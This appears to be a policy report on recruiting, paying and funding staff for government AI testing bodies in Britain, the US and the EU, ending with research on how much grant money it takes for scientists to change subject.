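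People who join may leave if they cannot progress. Wallich described rigid promotion structures as a source of frustration. At the institute, for example, level 5 pays £105,000 to £115,000 and level 6 starts at £125,000, so someone at the top of level 5 needs a promotion to get a further rise within the scale. Everyone at level 7 earns £145,000 and the next step is senior leader, so an excellent researcher who does not want to manage people may be unable to progress.

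### Paying above the normal scale

The AI Security Institute raises pay by adding a technical allowance to base salary. At level 7 the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, almost half of the £145,000 total. The government contributes 28.97 per cent of the base to the employee's pension, about £21,600 a year at this level, but nothing on the allowance. If the whole £145,000 were base salary, the contribution would be about £42,000, so the allowance is a fairly cheap way to raise headline pay.

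The allowance can also create large pay gaps within the civil service. If a policy official at level 5 received only the base salary, they would earn £61,620 while a researcher working alongside them earned up to £115,000. A department can defend this gap by citing what companies pay researchers, but other teams with scarce skills will ask for the same allowance.

American agencies have less room to raise pay. According to Salvador and colleagues, they can pay staff bonuses of up to 25 per cent of salary, or 50 per cent with permission from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency. A 25 per cent bonus would take someone at the top of the General Schedule to $244,000. A 50 per cent bonus would take them to $292,800, but salary and bonuses together cannot exceed $250,600. OPM can lift this limit for a few posts through "critical position pay". Salvador and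 colleagues cite median pay of over $500,000 for software engineers in the AI industry, about twice the limit.

IFP's cost estimate for CAISI assumes an average technical salary of $195,200. IFP suggests two ways to pay senior researchers more. CAISI's parent agency can appoint them to special senior scientific or senior-level posts, which are outside the ordinary grades, or hire them through the excepted service, a group of federal jobs exempt from the usual hiring rules. These options suit a few team leaders. An agency that used them for everyone would in effect be running a second pay system and would have to justify it to Congress.

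### Exemptions from the hiring rules

Britain has piloted "Class Approvals" at the institute. According to GovInsider, they allow quicker hiring while keeping interviews and oversight. The name suggests that officials approve a group of similar posts at once. This would remove a delay before each post is advertised, but the Treasury and the department's managers would have fewer chances to stop a post the team does not need. Neither the institute nor Wallich has said how many weeks the pilot saved.

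The American equivalents go further. In normal "competitive service" hiring, an agency has to rank applicants under detailed rules. Direct-hire authority lets it skip most of those rules when there is a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need, and the Office of Personnel Management has allowed this for technical AI jobs until 2028. Excepted-service hiring lets an agency approach particular people openly. Since 2003 the Pentagon has also been able to hire a limited number of "highly qualified experts" outside the normal rules and pay range. Salvador and colleagues want other agencies to be able to hire up to 20 AI experts each in the same way.

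All these exemptions make it easy for a manager to hire a person they know to be good, but just as easy to hire a friend, which the original rules existed to prevent. A reasonable compromise would be to let specialists choose whom to approach and have someone outside the team check the decision. The exemptions also do little to attract candidates. Salvador and colleagues concede that finding suitable applicants is harder than choosing among them.

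Veterans' preference, a legal advantage for former members of the armed forces, is harder to avoid. Pete Waterman, who runs a federal programme for approving cloud software, wrote in an August 2026 post that it had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His agency then temporarily put him on administrative leave. The case gives little evidence of how many candidates the preference excludes, but it suggests that officials take a risk when they criticise the rules in public.

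### Borrowing people for a few years

A government can also borrow specialists. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a federal agency can take staff on loan from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, and share their salaries with the lender. This works well for a volcanologist or a biosecurity researcher at a university, because the person keeps a job to return to. But the scheme does not cover ordinary companies, which have much of the expertise on frontier AI. The Pentagon has a separate exchange with companies, and Salvador and colleagues want Congress to extend it to AI jobs across government. IFP regards loans as a stopgap for CAISI, too piecemeal to support even a small version of the centre.

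Some of the institute's staff describe their time there as a government "tour of duty", according to The New York Times. A researcher may accept a large pay cut for two years but not for a whole career. However, the employer loses knowledge each time someone leaves. If a tester needs six months to learn the institute's methods and its dealings with companies, a two-year tour yields only eighteen months of full work before a replacement needs the same training.

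Fellowships are a more organised version of the same idea. The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme has brought experienced technologists into American agencies since 2012. FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* lists 17 fellows for 2026, on one-year terms at 10 agencies, including two at the standards agency that houses CAISI. Short-term staff are easy to dismiss, though, and the Trump administration dismissed some of the programme's fellows when it cut the federal workforce in February 2025. Wallich now works on the Astra Fellowship, an AI safety programme at the non-profit Constellation Institute, which aims to help employers find specialist talent. A fellowship outside government lets people build a record in a new field before they apply for a government job, at no cost to the department that later hires them.

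The Tech Force, the largest of these schemes, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, Salvador and colleagues report. By mid-November 2026 it had reached about half its goal of 1,000 people. Agencies pay the salaries, but the authors suggest that Congress spend $50 million to cover a third of them, which implies an average salary of about $150,000.

The Tech Force has not made up for recent losses. FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* reports that the federal IT workforce has shrunk by more than 16,500 since President Trump took office, over thirty times the number who had joined the Tech Force by November. Most of the posts are in software, data and cybersecurity, and the recruits are at the start of their careers. The scheme is good evidence that central recruitment can find many young engineers, but much weaker evidence that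 a government could find thirty people who know how to test whether a frontier model would help someone develop biological weapons.

The best-known model of fixed-term staffing is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. A 1998 law allowed it to appoint scientists and engineers outside the civil service rules for up to four years, with a possible extension of two. Its roughly 100 programme managers typically stay three to five years. Each chooses a problem, picks outside teams to work on it, and stops projects that are not going well. They get a research budget and a level of personal authority that many scientists would never have at a university or company, and the time limit gives them a reason to work quickly.

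Congress made the hiring authority permanent in 2016, and other American agencies and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) have adopted similar staffing, which suggests that people who know the model think it works. Its spread does not show how much short terms matter compared with DARPA's large budget and its ready customer in the armed forces. The model also suits programme managers, who can hand over a set of contracts, better than it suits an institute that runs its own tests and needs some staff who stay long enough to recognise unusual results.

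### The EU AI Office

The European Union hires in the same market under stricter rules. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate and fine the companies that make general-purpose AI models. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported that when the office opened in 2024, it had filled all its leadership posts except the chief scientific adviser and the head of the AI safety unit. Those two posts most needed scientific knowledge. Several of the others went to people who already worked at the Commission.

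The safety post stayed empty until December 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. The scientific adviser's post took longer to fill. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, reported in May 2025 that the Commission had advertised it in late 2024 and received dozens of applications. The office named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, days before its new powers began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). His appointment came about nineteen months after applications closed. Abate works on the mathematical verification of systems that involve chance, and the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead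 Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* says he will support the assessment of general-purpose models.

Long vacancies at the top can make it harder to fill the jobs below. *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, by Petropoulos and Reddel, argued that the office would struggle to attract specialists without a well-qualified scientific leader, and that the Commission should look outside its own staff for one. Britain's experience fits this argument, since its institute recruited some well-known researchers early and grew quickly afterwards. But the institute also had more money and fewer restrictions than the EU office, so the early appointments may explain only part of that growth.

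In May 2025 the AI Office had about 100 staff and planned to reach 140 by the end of the year. By that autumn it had more than 125 and hoped to recruit another 35, for a total of about 160. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares (2026), for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the office had 145 staff. Seven months after the deadline for its first target, the office was above that target but still short of 160.

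The compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team 38, a total of 72. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued in December 2024 that the two teams needed at least 200. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, subject to the 2027 budget, but these are probably largely the same jobs as the 40 or so it advertised. Even if all 38 went to the two teams, they would have 110 people. In October 2026 the safety team still had only about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises reporting by The New York Times.

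The jobs on offer for 2027 are for contract agents, a type of temporary staff. Their first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six years at most. This is long enough for a tour of duty, but an investigation of a large company, with appeals, could outlast the contracts of the people who started it. Applicants must be EU citizens and speak two EU languages, one of them thoroughly. The European Commission (2026) says that it recruits on merit and reserves no posts for any nationality, but Transformer reports informal pressure to keep a balance among the 27 member states. Exceptions to the citizenship rule are possible under certain conditions, but they are politically risky. In 2023, an American whom the Commission had chosen as chief competition economist withdrew after objections from the French president and others.

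Risto Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told Transformer that some candidates took other jobs while they waited for the AI Office to decide. The British institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, and could hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved there in 2025, and at least one person had moved the other way. These moves are too few to show which employer specialists prefer, but they do show that governments compete for specialists with each other as well as with companies.

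### What attracts people, and whether they stay

The institute advertises early access to several companies' models, plenty of computing power, direct links to the prime minister's office, freedom from product deadlines, talented colleagues and chances to publish. CAISI makes a similar pitch. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* describes the centre as "a startup within government" and mentions an office in San Francisco, so a recruit from an AI company might not have to move.

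Employers write advertisements to make jobs sound good, so what people give up to take a job is better evidence of its appeal. The New York Times found that many of the institute's staff had given up multimillion-dollar pay packages. For someone who worries about AI, the job offers influence over how a government responds, which is hard to get at any company. Staff can also test unreleased models from competing companies. Researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI see far more of their own company's models than the institute does, but they cannot routinely test a competitor's before release. If companies stopped sharing models with the institute, it would lose one of its best recruiting arguments and its main source of evidence.

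Motivation cannot make up for every frustration. Salvador and colleagues cite a survey in which only 47 per cent of federal workers thought their workplace meaningfully recognised differences in performance. They also report that in 2018 government technology specialists over 60 outnumbered those under 30 by four to one. A young researcher who has accepted half the pay for the mission may be especially impatient with an employer that seems not to notice good work.

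Statistics on hiring and retention are scarce. The Tech Force has released figures for interest, hires and starts, but it is too new to show how many people will stay beyond two years. The institute's advertisements and headcounts do not show how many people apply, how long hiring takes or how many leave. Growth is a poor substitute for these figures, because a team that hires 40 people and loses 30 grows by as much as one that hires 15 and loses 5, but keeps far less of its experience. A government that wanted to know whether its pay supplements worked could publish how many offers candidates refused, the reasons they gave and the share of researchers still there after two years.

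### Shares and jobs at AI companies

The people who know most about frontier models often own shares in the companies that make them. Ian Hogarth, who sold his Anthropic stake to chair the British institute, told The New York Times that the decision was "expensive" but right. It has since become more expensive. VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's stock market listing would value it at up to $1.4 trillion, about 350 times its value at the start of 2023. Early shares will have risen by less, because the company has issued many new ones.

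Suppose a tester owns $2 million of shares in a company, and a bad result from their team would cut the share price by 5 per cent. The result would cost them $100,000, more than half a year's pay at the institute's normal ceiling. Most testers would probably try to be honest, but the company's rivals and the public would have good reason to doubt a favourable report, and a testing institute without legal powers depends heavily on people believing its results.

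But a strict rule keeps out some of the best candidates. Salvador and colleagues say that AI experts hesitate to join the US government because they would have to sell most of their shares in technology companies and accept lower pay. The sums involved could be large. According to Anthropic's filing, holders of its stock options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September 2026. About $73 billion of that had vested, meaning that the holders had served long enough to use the options. Employees who leave normally lose any options that have not vested, which accounted for the remaining $46 billion or so. The listing could help governments a little, since it will make some employees rich enough not to care about salary.

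A softer rule would let staff keep their shares in a company but bar them from work on it. This works less well in AI than it might elsewhere, because the few leading developers compete directly. Someone who owns Anthropic shares could gain from a damaging report on OpenAI. For people who design tests, interpret results or negotiate with companies, requiring a sale seems worth losing some candidates. The case is weaker for a biologist who advises on one experiment and does not know which model it involves.

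A tester who has sold their shares in a company but hopes to work there next year still has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The Tech Force's partners, which include OpenAI and xAI, are to create paths into the private sector for people who finish their terms. Under the program, companies can also nominate their own managers to serve in government on unpaid leave, and those managers still have an employer to go back to. The part-time reserve that Salvador and colleagues propose would go further by letting specialists keep their company jobs while working for the government up to 130 days a year.

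Even so, a long ban on joining AI companies would probably do more harm than good. Few people would accept a two-year government post if it shut them out of their own industry afterwards, and those who did might have the fewest other options. Former testers can also be useful inside companies because they know what a serious evaluation looks like. A narrower rule would do less harm. It could bar staff from testing a company while they are discussing a job there, and from dealing with their old team on the company's behalf for about a year after they leave. The Commission's advertisement for the AI Office says only that its posts will be subject to rules on conflicts of interest. The details matter more there than in Britain, because the office's staff can help to decide whether a company is fined.

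## How much does a team cost, and where does the money come from?

Salary is less than half the cost of employing an AI researcher in the US government. IFP worked out the full cost in 2026 for CAISI, the American AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It estimated that a limited centre would need $26 million a year, and one equipped to do everything the government had asked of it would need $84 million. CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year (October 2025 to September 2026).

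The limited centre would test new American and foreign models for the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and send a small team to international standards meetings. The equipped centre would run more tests more often. It would also help intelligence agencies decide what to find out about foreign AI projects, and help set up a network through which banks and utilities could warn each other of AI-enabled attacks.

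### From tasks to posts to dollars

IFP sorted the tasks that the Trump administration had given CAISI into four groups and estimated the staff each group would need. It budgeted every post at the top General Schedule salary, $195,200. Multiplying that by 1.8 to cover benefits, equipment and other running costs gives $351,360 a post. Dividing IFP's staff costs for the equipped centre by $351,360 gives the number of posts in its estimate.

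| Task | Staff cost | Posts implied |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor the field and run the tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings and work with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 148 |

IFP then adds 10 per cent for other overheads. On top of that new total, it adds 10 per cent for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing. For a team of twenty, the sums are:

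- 20 posts at $351,360 cost $7.03 million;
- 10 per cent for overheads brings this to $7.73 million;
- contracts ($0.77 million) and computing ($0.62 million) bring it to $9.12 million.

The team would also need managers and administrators. IFP allows roughly one for every six to ten technical staff, so a team of twenty would need two or three, raising the total cost to between $10.0 million and $10.5 million. Congress appropriated $10 million to CAISI for 2026, enough for about twenty specialists and their support staff.

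Each post in this example costs about $456,000 a year, or 2.3 times the salary. At that rate, $26 million pays for 57 people and $84 million for 184. The administration's budget request works out to a similar figure, about $472,000 a post. It requested $16.053 million and 34 new posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing. The two figures are not fully independent, since IFP took its multiplier from an earlier NIST budget document, but their similarity makes a large error in the cost per post less likely.

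### Where the estimate is weak

The number of posts is much less certain than the cost of each. It is IFP's informed judgement of how many people each task needs, based on conversations with people at leading testing organisations and on staffing at similar bodies. Nearly half of the 148 posts are for developing tests and standards. IFP expects most tests to last for years before they need major changes, which would free the people who built them for other work, but that seems optimistic. The British institute's results show models going from apprentice-level cyber tasks to expert ones in about two years, and a test that every new model passes is of little use. If tests become too easy that quickly, CAISI would have to keep rebuilding them.

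IFP admits that using one salary for everyone overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. The errors partly cancel out, but a centre that hired well would probably cost more than the estimate. Paying five of the twenty specialists an extra $50,000 each would add nearly $600,000 if the other costs rose in proportion.

The 1.8 multiplier comes from NIST as a whole, where many scientists work in laboratories with expensive instruments. An AI team needs less of that equipment. The multiplier also seems to cover most running costs, so the extra 10 per cent for overheads may count some of them twice.

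Computing, on the other hand, could raise the cost. The 8 per cent allowance comes to about $31,000 a year for each of the twenty specialists, but the cost of computing depends mostly on how many models a team tests, how long each test runs and how often the team repeats it. IFP itself points out that finding the limits of what a model can do requires experiments with different set-ups. One long series of tests on AI agents could use up a small team's allowance.

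The ratios also fall slightly short of the published total of $84 million, giving $74 million to $79 million when applied to $52 million of staff costs. The published total must therefore include more support staff than the ratios suggest, or some other cost.

IFP is an advocate as well as an analyst, and was one of 26 signatories of a letter asking House appropriators to increase funding for NIST (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). But some politicians have suggested similar sums. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, said in July that CAISI would need close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He had also said that nobody could yet know the exact figure.

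### What the comparison with Britain shows

The AI Security Institute's funding of £66 million (about $89 million) a year is close to IFP's figure for an equipped centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Roughly 250 people worked at the institute in August 2025, so its funding works out to £264,000 (about $355,000) per person. That is a fifth less than IFP's figure per person, probably in part because British salaries are lower and the institute has priority access to public supercomputers.

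IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. This looks too high. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year and the British public sector about £1.3 trillion ($1.75 trillion), so the equivalent would be around $355 million, or somewhat over $500 million if American state and local spending is included. IFP may have used a narrower measure of British spending, such as departmental budgets without pensions and debt interest.

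Even the lower figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because a country with four times the budget doesn't have four times as many frontier models to test, and a good test costs about the same to build in Washington as in London. The comparison is more useful as evidence of priorities. Britain has a smaller budget and fewer of the leading AI developers, yet it spends more in absolute terms, so the United States could afford to match it.

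The comparison is also incomplete because CAISI's budget is only part of US spending on AI testing and standards. The statement accompanying the 2026 appropriation, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, including CAISI's funding.

Transformer found that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISI. The institute's bigger budget probably helped, but CAISI has also had less political backing, and the documents include only what the companies chose to credit.

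### CAISI's money in Congress

American agencies usually depend on annual appropriations. Congress can authorise a programme, which gives it a legal basis and may set a spending limit but doesn't fund it.

Congress settled the 2026 budget for NIST in January 2026, more than three months into the fiscal year. A government shutdown had taken up the first 43 days, according to NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown*. The statement accompanying the budget gave CAISI "up to" $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years, whereas the $55 million for all of NIST's AI work was a minimum.

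NIST was not especially short of money that year. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that $405 million of the agency's main research account went to projects that members of Congress had chosen, about forty times CAISI's share.

The other $5 million or so came from a loan. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the federal government, lent CAISI $10 million over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The loan was for developing AI tests and guidance to help agencies adopt AI safely, which is a narrower purpose than CAISI's full list of tasks. Since February 2024 the fund has required agencies to repay at least half of any new investment, and since May 2025 it has preferred full repayment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. If the 2024 terms apply to CAISI's loan, CAISI will have to repay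 at least $5 million, which equals half of a year's appropriation.

For fiscal year 2027 the administration asked Congress to raise the budget from $11 million to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee and IFP, or to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal, who work at NIST. The administration requested $17.0 million more for AI at NIST, made up of $16.053 million to expand CAISI and $0.947 million in adjustments to existing budgets. The lower total probably includes only the expansion, and the higher total the whole increase.

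The same request would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, from $1,847 million to $854 million. Much of that cut would come from ending projects chosen by members of Congress, but even excluding those projects, NIST's budget would fall by 28 per cent. CAISI would therefore grow while NIST as a whole shrank, and staff in NIST's laboratories might resent that.

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered CAISI less, providing "up to" $15 million in the report on its 2027 spending bill. NIST would also have to use that money to run a grant programme on the security and location tracking of AI chips. The full $15 million would raise the appropriation by half but only match what CAISI had in 2026 with the loan, and the chip grants would leave less for testing.

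A separate bill would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee advanced it in June. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million, then withdrew it. According to Transformer, House rules prevented the bill from authorising more than the appropriations committee's ceiling of $20 million. Even if the bill passed, appropriators could give CAISI less.

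The Senate Appropriations Committee released its draft bill for NIST and related agencies on 12 November 2026, six weeks into the new fiscal year. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, 2026) puts NIST's total at $1.1 billion, well above the administration's request, but gives no separate figure for CAISI.

By the end of November Congress had enacted none of the twelve spending bills for 2027. The House had passed three and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. A continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally keeps agencies at their existing funding levels, was due to expire on 11 December. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that another stopgap was the most likely outcome and that the administration had suggested that it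 run until 31 March.

If that happens, CAISI could be funded at its old rate for half the fiscal year. Without a new loan, it would have about $5 million for those six months. If Congress then voted the full $27 million, it would have $22 million for the other six months, more than four times as much. It would struggle to use the money well, because the new posts would take months to fill.

### Other ways to pay

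| Route | Speed | Size | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Over a year from planning to spending | Whatever Congress agrees | Usually renewed, often late |
| Multi-year settlement | Slow to agree, then quick each year | £240 million over four years in Britain | Good, unless the government reopens it |
| Reallocation inside an agency | Months | Potentially tens of millions of dollars | Lasts as long as managers' priorities |
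| Payment by other agencies | Months | Small | Ends with each piece of work |
| Foundation taking private gifts | Needs a new law first | Depends on donors | Depends on donors |

Annual appropriations are slow because agencies plan so far ahead. In June 2026, NIST was already working on its 2028 request, for money that would arrive in October 2027 at the earliest. But appropriations also offer some protection from White House cuts, which a programme that depended only on the White House would not have. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reports that Congress mostly ignored the administration's proposed cuts to science for 2026, including a 57 per cent cut to the National Science Foundation.

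A multi-year settlement suits hiring better because a manager can offer someone a three-year post knowing roughly how much money will be available, though a later government can still change the settlement. American appropriators can get part of this benefit by letting an agency carry money over. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft would let the International Trade Administration keep $102 million of its $590 million until September 2028. A similar provision for CAISI would reduce the pressure to rush spending when money arrives late, though it would not guarantee another appropriation.

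Reallocation is probably the quickest way to find a substantial sum. IFP says roughly 70 per cent of NIST's main research account is flexible. If the same share applies to the $844 million that the laboratories received in 2026, managers could move about $590 million. Fully equipping CAISI would take about 12 per cent of that. In 2025, NIST planned a smaller reallocation of $18 million to AI and quantum technology under a flat budget.

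The drawback is the loss of work in other fields. The 2027 request adds $17 million for AI at NIST but cuts $28 million from quantum science and $19 million from biotechnology. Some of the biotechnology work may also reduce catastrophic risk, so an agency that shifts money to AI could weaken its defences against another danger.

One-off funds work best for one-off costs. IFP suggests using the Commerce Department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. That money could buy computers or pay to build a set of tests, but salaries continue after it runs out. The Technology Modernization Fund is an especially uncertain source. Congress gave it $1 billion in 2021 and took back $100 million in 2024, and appropriators in both chambers have proposed only $5 million for 2027. That would be half the size of CAISI's earlier loan and would have to serve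 the whole government.

Other agencies can also buy tests from CAISI under the Economy Act, which lets one federal agency pay another for work. A $1 million order would cover about two posts for a year. Such orders show that the buyer values the work, but they fund answers to questions the buyer already has. A department is less likely to pay for a general search for dangers that nobody has noticed yet. CAISI also needs specialists on its staff before it can accept an order. IFP considers these orders, like borrowed staff, only a stopgap.

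The proposed EPIC Act would create a NIST Foundation to accept money from companies and charities. Members of Congress first introduced it in the 2023–24 session, so it has not been a quick source of funds. IFP sees the foundation as a way to pay for fellowships and joint projects with industry, while appropriations would continue to fund CAISI's main work. That division makes sense because the companies with the most money to give include those whose models CAISI tests, and their gifts would raise fewer doubts if they paid for graduate fellowships than if they paid the testers.

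## How much money does it take to make a scientist change subject?

A government that lacks the researchers it needs can pay outside scientists to take up a neglected subject. The best evidence on the cost comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), which used NIH grant applications to estimate how much funding it takes to change what medical researchers work on. In a later summary, Myers put the cost of a 30 per cent change of direction at roughly $4 million. At IFP's cost per post for CAISI, the same money would employ a specialist for almost nine years. The comparison slightly understates the value of grants, because the $4 million would also pay for a laboratory, assistants and several years of research.

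### How scientists respond to targeted calls

Most NIH applicants choose their own subjects, but the agency also publishes targeted calls, known as requests for applications. The calls that Myers studied each set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. A scientist who ignores a call can still enter the open competition, so a decision to apply suggests that the money was worth the change of direction.

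The calls resemble what a funder of catastrophic-risk research would want to do. NIH staff told Myers that they used them to fund areas of science where the agency had no active grants. Congress also influences the topics, though usually loosely. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, members of Congress asked for research on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a wider call for countermeasures against a long list of pathogens.

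To measure how big a change of subject each call would require of a scientist, Myers compared its text with the scientist's earlier publications. He used the algorithm that finds related articles in PubMed, the main database of medical papers. The algorithm gives a topic in a document more weight if the document uses it often and few other documents do. It then multiplies the two documents' weights for each topic and adds up the products. Two papers that both discuss a rare virus at length will score much higher than two that both mention cells.

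Myers then paired scientists with calls, which gave about 20.2 million possible applications. Scientists made only about 5.5 of every 10,000, or some 11,000 in all. For scientist *i* and call *j*, he wrote the expected payoff from applying as:

Vᵢⱼ = W(sᵢⱼ, pⱼ, n̂ᵢⱼ, Xⱼ, ξᵢⱼ) − C(Xⱼ, sᵢⱼ, ξᵢⱼ)

W is what the scientist expects to gain and C is the cost of entering. The other symbols are:

- s, the similarity between the scientist's past work and the call;
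- p, the total money available;
- n̂, the number of rivals the scientist expects;
- X, the visible features of the call, such as its year and the NIH institute that issued it;
- ξ, anything else that scientists care about but an economist cannot observe.

Similarity appears in both W and C because a familiar topic can improve the chance of winning and also make the project easier to start. To estimate the model, Myers assumed that these influences add up:

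Entryᵢⱼ = F(sᵢⱼ) + G(pⱼ) + δn̂ᵢⱼ + γXⱼ + ξᵢⱼ + μᵢⱼ

Entry is 1 if the scientist applies and 0 otherwise, F and G are the effects of similarity and money, δ and γ are the effects of rivals and visible features, and μ is random noise. The "elasticity" in the title is the rate at which scientists trade similarity for money:

ε = ∂s/∂p = (∂V/∂p) ÷ (∂V/∂s)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra $1 million raises the chance of applying by 2 in 10,000, and ten more points of similarity raise it by 8 in 10,000. The extra $1 million would then make up for 2.5 points of lost similarity.

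Expected competition is the hardest part to estimate, because the data show only how many people applied. If a call attracted many applicants for reasons missing from the data, using that number could make it look as if scientists prefer more competition. Myers instead predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the call's features and the scientist's similarity to the call, then added up the predictions for everyone else. In one version of the model, accounting for competition this way raised the estimated effect of money by more than two-thirds, probably because more money also attracts more competitors.

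Even then, similarity to a call mattered much more than money. Myers scored similarity in several ways, most of which can be compared with money in standard deviations, a measure of how widely values spread around their average. With rivals taken into account, an extra standard deviation of similarity raised the chance of applying by 3.2 to 5.6 times as much as an extra standard deviation of money. The effect of similarity was also concentrated among a few people. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

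### What the $4 million figure means

A 30 per cent change is smaller than it sounds. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be to test a dengue vaccine in the same animals. A more typical one, a standard deviation further away, would be a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. A funder would have to offer about four times as much money in expectation for the typical project to make it as attractive as the close one. By this standard, moving from vaccine trials to studying how societies survive a pandemic would be a very large change.

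The words "in expectation" matter because most applicants do not win. An expected $4 million could be a certain grant of that size or, taken literally, a one-in-five chance of $20 million. The calls in the study offered $2 million to $3 million each, so the estimate extrapolates from a trade-off seen among modest sums to a much larger one. It therefore supports the conclusion that redirection is expensive better than it supports a specific budget figure.

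A real programme might also pay less than the estimate. The estimate describes a typical scientist, but a funder needs only the few who are most willing to move. The average applicant to a targeted call was one of about 25, out of roughly 140,000 potential applicants. Scientists also make 30 per cent changes quite often without a $4 million offer, presumably to pursue an idea. The NIH used calls partly to fill gaps, so some of the apparent cost of moving may be dislike of the topics. If so, the estimate is too high for a subject that scientists already find interesting but cannot get funded.

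Part of the cost is equipment. A single laboratory instrument often costs more than $100,000, so a biologist who changes methods may have to spend a lot on replacements. A mathematician or an AI researcher needs less equipment, but still has to learn a new literature and find new collaborators, and could probably earn more at a company. We cannot tell from Myers's data whether changing subject would cost more or less outside medicine.

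Some accounts of the study rely on a 2018 draft, which differs from the published article. The draft's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a change of one standard deviation would take a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. That is $4 million over a four-year grant, so Myers's later figure may be much the same estimate stated as a total. The conclusion about value for money changed more. In the draft, the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research looked quite similar, but Myers found in the published version that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants.

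### What the winners did with the money

Persuading someone to apply is only useful if the grant then changes their research. Myers isolated the grant's effect by using the NIH institutes' separate budgets, which can give proposals of equal quality different chances of success. Simply comparing winners with losers would mislead, since the winners probably had better proposals.

Winners published more than comparable losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. ACSH, an American group that writes about science policy, reported from the draft that winners produced 16 to 24 per cent more publications. The money therefore paid for some research that the same scientists would not otherwise have done. Science as a whole may have gained less, because the winners may have dropped other useful work.

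The extra output and the change of direction both faded after four to five years. Myers concluded that a lasting change might need much larger sums. But the result covers only the winners' own publications, so it would miss a student who trained on the grant and stayed in the field, or a database that others kept using.

### The pivot penalty

Scientists may ask for so much money partly because they expect their work to suffer when they change subject. Hill and four co-authors tested this idea in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science* (2021), and *Nature* published an expanded version in 2025 as *The pivot penalty in research*. The researchers measured how far a scientist had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the scientist's earlier work. A pivot is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, so it runs from 0 (the same journals in the same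 proportions) to 1 (no journals in common).

Suppose a volcanologist's earlier papers cited a volcanology journal 8 times and a general geophysics journal 6 times. A new paper on food shortages after an eruption cites the geophysics journal 3 times and a farming journal 4 times.

- Multiply the counts for each journal and add them: (8 × 0) + (6 × 3) + (0 × 4) = 18.
- Find the length of each list: √(8² + 6²) = 10 and √(3² + 4²) = 5.
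- Divide 18 by 10 × 5 to get a cosine similarity of 0.36.
- Subtract this from 1 to get a pivot of 0.64.

If the new paper had cited the volcanology journal 4 times and the geophysics journal 3 times, the proportions would match the earlier work and the pivot would be 0.

The *Nature* article applied this measure to 25.8 million papers. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4 per cent were among the most cited 5 per cent in their field and year, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades. Patents showed a similar pattern.

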